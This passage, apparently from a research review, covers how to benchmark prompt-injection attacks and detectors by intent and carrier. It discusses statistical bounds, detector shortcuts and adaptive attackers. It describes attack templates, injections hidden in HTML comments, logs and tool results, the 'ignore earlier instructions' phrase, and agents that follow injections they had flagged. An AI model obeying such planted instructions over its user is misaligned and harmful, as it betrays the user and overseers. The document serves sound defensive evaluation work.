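Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by construction because, they argue, an attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording while keeping the same construction. On this view, the carrier is incidental, and a benchmark that covered 20 carriers with one type of wording would mostly repeat the same test.

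The competition gives this objection some support. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with minimal changes on nine models and in 21 scenarios, half of the total, so it was not tied to one goal or one place. The wrappers that Ye and colleagues put around a single fixed command also made a larger difference than most comparisons between carriers have found.

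Attackers can easily switch carriers, but their success rate can differ between them. With GPT-4, the same BIPIA instructions succeeded more than twice as often in tables as in emails. Dziemian and colleagues compared 27 attack strategies and listed the three most successful in each setting. Only one, chaining a harmful shell command to harmless ones, appeared on more than one list. The best strategy may therefore depend on where the attacker puts the instruction and what it is meant to do.

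Unlike construction labels, carrier labels also help defenders choose filters and work out who could have written an instruction, no matter how the next attack is worded.

Damianakis and Psounis do not dispute this. They record delivery as metadata in their collection of attacks, and they define a shared construction by comparing injections that have the same request and delivery. Comparing two constructions fairly requires holding intent and carrier constant, and comparing two carriers fairly requires the same mix of constructions in each. Construction is therefore a good candidate for a third label alongside intent and carrier, but it should not replace them.

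### Cells with too few attacks

A more practical objection is that crossing the labels leaves too few attacks in each cell. Five intents and nine carriers make 45 cells, so if AgentDojo's 629 cases were spread evenly, each cell would contain about 14.

With so few attacks, even a perfect result proves little. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, known as a one-sided 95% upper bound:

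upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tries without a success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1% |

To rule out success rates above 1% in all 45 cells, a tester would need at least 13,455 runs, even if no attack succeeded. Ruling out rates above 5% would take at least 2,655. The row with 129 tries is the browser result for Claude Opus 5, so zero successes there are compatible with a true rate of about 2% on similar scenarios.

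New attacks add more information than further runs of old ones. If a tester runs five attacks five times each and reruns always give the same result, the 25 tries count as only five, and the upper bound on the success rate is 45%. Reruns do vary somewhat, so the effective number of tries is between five and 25.

Even when a test set has only two attacks with a particular combination of intent and carrier, an overall success rate averaged over 600 others does not show how the system handles that combination. A table of results by intent and carrier at least shows which combinations have too few attacks, and testers have several ways to reduce the shortage.

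A tester can use partial crossing, which means leaving out impossible or irrelevant combinations of intent and carrier and testing a selection of the rest. With five intents and nine carriers, a minimal design would test one intent in all nine carriers and the other four intents in only one of those carriers. This covers 13 combinations instead of 45, so 2,655 runs would provide about 204 per combination instead of 59. The tester can then use the additive formula to predict results for the untested combinations.

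The prediction can fail badly if intent and carrier interact. Suppose the tester of System A had measured only emailed disclosure (0%), disclosure in code comments (40%) and emailed sabotage (40%). Adding the two 40-point increases predicts 80% for sabotage in code comments, but the true rate is 0%. A sensible evaluation therefore includes some extra cells just to check the predictions, and full tests of any cell where a wrong prediction would do serious damage.

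Software testers often use pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values occurs in at least one test, instead of trying every full combination. Chang and colleagues used this idea to find the gaps across nine benchmarks, because the properties form 512 full combinations, too many to cover. Designers can use a list of missing pairs to decide which cases to write next.

Pairwise coverage means testing every pair of values from different properties at least once. With only intents and carriers, this doesn't reduce the number of cases, because each pair is already a cell. It becomes useful when testers add more properties. Five intents, nine carriers, six classes of construction and two kinds of visibility make 540 full combinations, but 54 well-chosen cases can include every pair. One case per pair is too few to estimate a success rate, but it ensures that no pair goes untested, and testers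 can then run more tests on the pairs where an attack succeeds.

**Pooled estimates.** Statistical models can combine the results of a small cell with those of related cells. In a simple version, the tester first predicts the cell's rate p from its intent and carrier, and then calculates:

estimate = (s + k × p) / (n + k)

Here s is the number of successes in n tries, and k is the number of tries the prediction counts for. With a predicted rate of 20% and k = 20, a cell with no success in 5 tries gets an estimate of 16%, and a cell with no success in 200 tries gets 1.8%. The prediction has less influence as the number of tries grows. The tester can choose k by checking how far the observed rates in well-tested cells differ from the predicted rates, and should make k small if they differ a lot.

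Pooling makes the estimates steadier, but it also pulls real exceptions towards the average. An unusually weak cell with five attacks could therefore look ordinary. Testers should publish the raw counts beside any pooled estimate so that readers can see whether each rate comes mainly from measurements or from the model.

### Attackers who read the results

Attackers may respond to what testers measure. If a company publishes a table showing that attacks succeed most often through code comments, attackers can switch to that carrier. If they do, the shares in the reweighting formula will be out of date, and the estimated success rate will be too low.

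For an attacker who can choose freely, the most relevant number is the highest success rate among the cells they can reach. For System X, that is 40% if the assistant reads code written by strangers and 5% if it reads only emails. The overall rate of 33% understates the risk in the first case and greatly overstates it in the second. An attacker's access and goal also limit which cells matter. Someone who can only send emails can't edit a tool description, and someone who wants an invoice gains nothing from a cell where only false totals succeed.

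The success rate for a given pairing of intent and carrier can also rise as attackers refine their wording. Anthropic tries to account for this in browser tests by using an automated attacker that combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts per environment. Results from such a test are not comparable with results from one fixed template, so a table of success rates by intent and carrier should state how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacks could adapt.

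If developers train a model on a benchmark's cases, the attack success rate will fall in the cells that the benchmark covers and may stay the same elsewhere. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and current models. Testers can also keep some cases secret. When they replace old attacks with new ones, they should keep the number in each cell constant or compare the rates cell by cell. Otherwise the overall rate could fall just because the new edition contains fewer attacks of the kinds that usually succeed.

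## Detectors that learn the carrier instead of the instruction

A detector can score well on a test without recognising instructions. Suppose its developer trains it on 1,000 emails with an injected instruction in an HTML comment and 1,000 harmless emails with no comments. A rule that flags every email with an HTML comment would classify all 2,000 correctly, and would do equally well on test emails from the same collection. But it would miss the invoice attack if the attacker moved the instruction to the visible body, and it would flag harmless newsletters whose software leaves comments in the HTML.

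A shortcut is a clue that separates attacks from harmless content in the training data but is not what makes them attacks. Formats, topics and stock phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, can become shortcuts.

### Why ordinary test sets hide shortcuts

Developers usually pool several datasets, shuffle them and set part of the pool aside for testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares this with a stricter test, which trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats for each dataset. The comparison used probes on 18 datasets with 105,000 samples, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless text.

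The score was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack above a random harmless item. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can label an example from any of these correctly just by recognising its dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. The harmless sets include the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's mail, so a probe could learn to treat anything formatted like an email as safe, which would be dangerous in a mailbox assistant.

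The test cannot show which shortcut failed, because a new dataset usually changes the carrier, the intent and the way the examples were built at once. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), for example, uses standalone prompts to represent direct injection and BIPIA to represent indirect injection, but the two sets also have different authors and attacks.

### Leaving out one carrier, one intent or one combination

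With intent and carrier labels, a tester can train four versions of a detector and test them all on the same new disclosure attacks in HTML comments. The numbers below are invented.

| Left out of the training data | Test attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| All disclosure attacks | 8% |
| Everything in HTML comments | 60% |
| Only disclosure attacks in HTML comments | 9% |

This detector handles an unfamiliar intent but not an unfamiliar carrier. Its developer could fix most of the problem by adding attacks in HTML comments to the training data, whatever their intent. If the last row were also 60%, the detector would need examples of the particular combination of intent and carrier, which would make training data much more expensive to collect.

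The four training sets should be the same size. The test attacks should use new wording, so that the detector can't catch them by recognising a familiar phrase. When the tester removes a carrier's attacks from the training set, the tester must also remove the harmless examples in that carrier. If the tester removed only the attacks in HTML comments, for example, the remaining comments would all be harmless, and the detector might learn that comments are safe.

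Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran a test similar to the carrier part of this one on PIGuard, the detector that blocked many harmless tasks in the AutoDojo study. PIGuard's training data includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu put all 62 into product names in τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the tool results with a familiar instruction and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar one. Only nine instructions were unfamiliar, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that seeing an instruction in training helped PIGuard detect it in a new carrier.

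PIGuard was much better at detecting new attacks when they appeared in a kind of carrier it had seen in training. It had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as emails with and without injections. At a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark, it detected 95.1% of BIPIA attacks that were absent from its training data, but only 2.1% of AgentDojo attacks. The benchmarks also differ in their attacks and the goals of those attacks, so the carrier may not explain the whole difference.

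Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. It detected 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found none of the benchmarks' attack text.

Detection rates also varied with intent. Some BIPIA attacks contain instructions for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard detected 93% of these, and the next best detector 39%. Sheltron detected 87% of the attacks that alter the answer to the user's own question, but only 16% of the code attacks meant to change the user's system. BIPIA keeps its code attacks separate from its text attacks, so this gap could come from the intent, the carrier or both.

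*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector on three of four attack families at a time and tested it on the fourth. On average, the detector found 99.98% of the unseen attacks, with no false alarms. But the attacks in all four families were meant to extract the system prompt, so the intent never changed. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same pool.

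In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a detector trained on Enron emails had an AUC of at least 0.9996 on other collections, including Wikipedia, when every document was cut to 100 words. When the documents kept their natural lengths, the threshold had to be adjusted. A detector can rank attacks above harmless text in every carrier and still need a different threshold for each.

### False alarms on harmless content

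Detectors can also flag harmless text, and their false-positive rates can vary widely by carrier. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails in Liu's test, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A combined false-positive rate could hide this difference. If a test set contained 90% web pages and 10% AgentDojo results, the overall rate would be about 3.5%, a poor estimate for an agent that reads mostly tool results.

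PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that confirmed a password change and contained no instruction. Liu estimates that PIGuard would stop 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, because an agent reads several results per task.

Formatting caused many of the false alarms. When Liu removed markup from harmless README files, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. On AgentDojo's test with injections, removing the field names from tool results lowered the rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with hardly any change in the share of attacks detected. Even so, PIGuard detected only 3.0% of the attacks when Liu set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

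### Position, trigger words and topic

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for shortcuts using only harmless inputs, so every refusal was an error. It covered five detectors and two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, which teach the model itself to resist injections.

To test position, each prompt contained two unrelated multiple-choice questions, and the model was asked to answer both. The table gives the share of questions each model failed to answer from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

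| Model and training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Mistral results are better evidence of a position shortcut than the Llama results, because Mistral received both questions in one user message. Li and colleagues put Llama's second question in a separate "input" section, and StruQ and SecAlign train models to ignore instructions in the data section of a prompt, so skipping that question may be the intended behaviour. Li and colleagues also counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so some of the counted refusals may be formatting mistakes.

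Training data could easily teach a detector to recognize the carrier instead of the instruction. Most of INFUSE's attack templates, for example, put the instruction at the end of the content, so a detector trained on them might learn to flag whatever text comes last.

For trigger words, Li and colleagues used 113 harmless prompts, each with three words that are common in attacks. Lakera's detector flagged 58.5% of them, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but those were different prompts. Removing the trigger words from the same prompts is a fairer test:

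| Detector | With trigger words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for more than half of ProtectAI's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's, but hardly any of Deepset's. Something else in these prompts must have triggered the rest.

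The evidence about topic is the weakest. Llama 3's average accuracy on three academic tests fell from 31.6% to 12.8% after StruQ training. Li and colleagues attribute this to subjects missing from the training data, but they did not compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. StruQ may have made the model worse at answering questions in general.

### One injection in three text views

The detection tests in BrowseSafe++, the benchmark built mostly from injections that a browser agent encountered, come closest to a controlled test of form. Chen and colleagues showed detectors each attacked page, and the same page without the injection, as HTML, Markdown and an accessibility tree.

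The twins make topic and layout useless for detecting injections. If all the attacked pages were forums and all the clean ones were news sites, a detector could learn to flag forums. With twins, every forum page appears once with an injection and once without, so a detector that flags all forum pages is wrong about half of them.

Chen and colleagues also used the twins to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector with 0.8 billion parameters. Besides the usual penalty for wrong classifications, the training adds a penalty for each pair of pages:

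pair penalty = ln(1 + e^(0.5 − a + c))

Here a is the score of the attacked page and c is the score of its clean twin. If both pages score 3, the penalty is 0.97. If the attacked page still scores 3 but the clean page scores 1, the penalty falls to 0.20. The detector can lower the penalty only by responding to something that differs between the two pages.

There are other such differences besides the instruction. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common. A language model also rewrote much of the surrounding page to protect privacy, while the injection kept its original wording. BrowseSafe-Guard could therefore have learned to detect passages that do not match their surroundings. Giving each clean twin a harmless passage in the same language, place and style as the injection would remove that clue.

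The test used 9,175 pairs that were not in the training set. The table gives each detector's F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 93.26 | 92.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 91.30 | 91.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 84.89 | 84.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.06 | 70.38 | 76.25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 77.98 | 71.81 | 78.43 |
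| Mistral NeMo | 54.39 | 60.64 | 64.09 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores barely changed between views, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages in each one. BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML and 7.40% in Markdown, although it had trained on all three views. Its overall error rate was about four times as high in Markdown as in HTML. Mistral NeMo's F1 was highest on the accessibility tree mainly because it flagged more pages there, both clean and injected.

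A detector's total can also hide changes in which attacks it finds. GPT-OSS 20B detected 73.70% of the attacks in its best view, but 87.68% in at least one of the three views. Detection also depended on how the attack was constructed. Chen and colleagues report that detection in Markdown fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that manipulate the model's role, override its preferences or offer it tools, but by only 4.17 points for plain commands to ignore earlier instructions.

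Changing the view affects some detectors much more than others, but all three text views come from the same web page and have the same surrounding content. Moving an injection from a web page to an email or an error log would change much more, and GPT-6 Astra's steady scores don't show that it would perform equally well there. The filters that missed nearly all of LogJack's attacks reportedly caught the same instructions outside the logs.

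Chen and colleagues count their pages by 18 placements and six attacker goals but do not report detection scores for either. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that in the earlier BrowseSafe benchmark, attacks in HTML comments were easier to detect than those in visible areas such as footers. The detectors could have recognized the hidden instructions better, or they could have treated comments themselves as suspicious. Testing them on harmless comments would help distinguish these explanations.

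### Recognising an injection and resisting it

A model that flags an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues ran 15 models twice on the attacked pages, once as detectors and once as agents doing the user's task. In 74.15% of the 11,035 cases where an agent followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

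The different instructions in the two tests probably explain part of the gap. As a detector, the model received a policy describing prompt injections and only had to classify the page. As an agent, it was told to carry out every step of a task without pausing for confirmation, and nothing reminded it to check the page first. Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% of attacked pages in Markdown, so it could recognise almost any injection that it followed.

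The agent test also counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection requested. In a separate test that required an attack to achieve the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of tasks. The 19.74% therefore measures how often recognition failed to prevent some influence, and is not an attack success rate.

Running a detector before the agent reads a page can help, but attackers can adapt to it. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. They then gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts per task, the first with the original injection and the rest with revised versions. Attacks eventually succeeded on 84.18% of tasks with the detector and 93.55% without it. The detector also reduced the share of clean tasks that the agent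 completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

The detector was more effective when the attacker wanted to change something outside the answer, such as a file or a message. It lowered the success rate of those attacks from 82.13% to 66.67%, and that of attacks meant only to change the answer from 98.00% to 91.29%.
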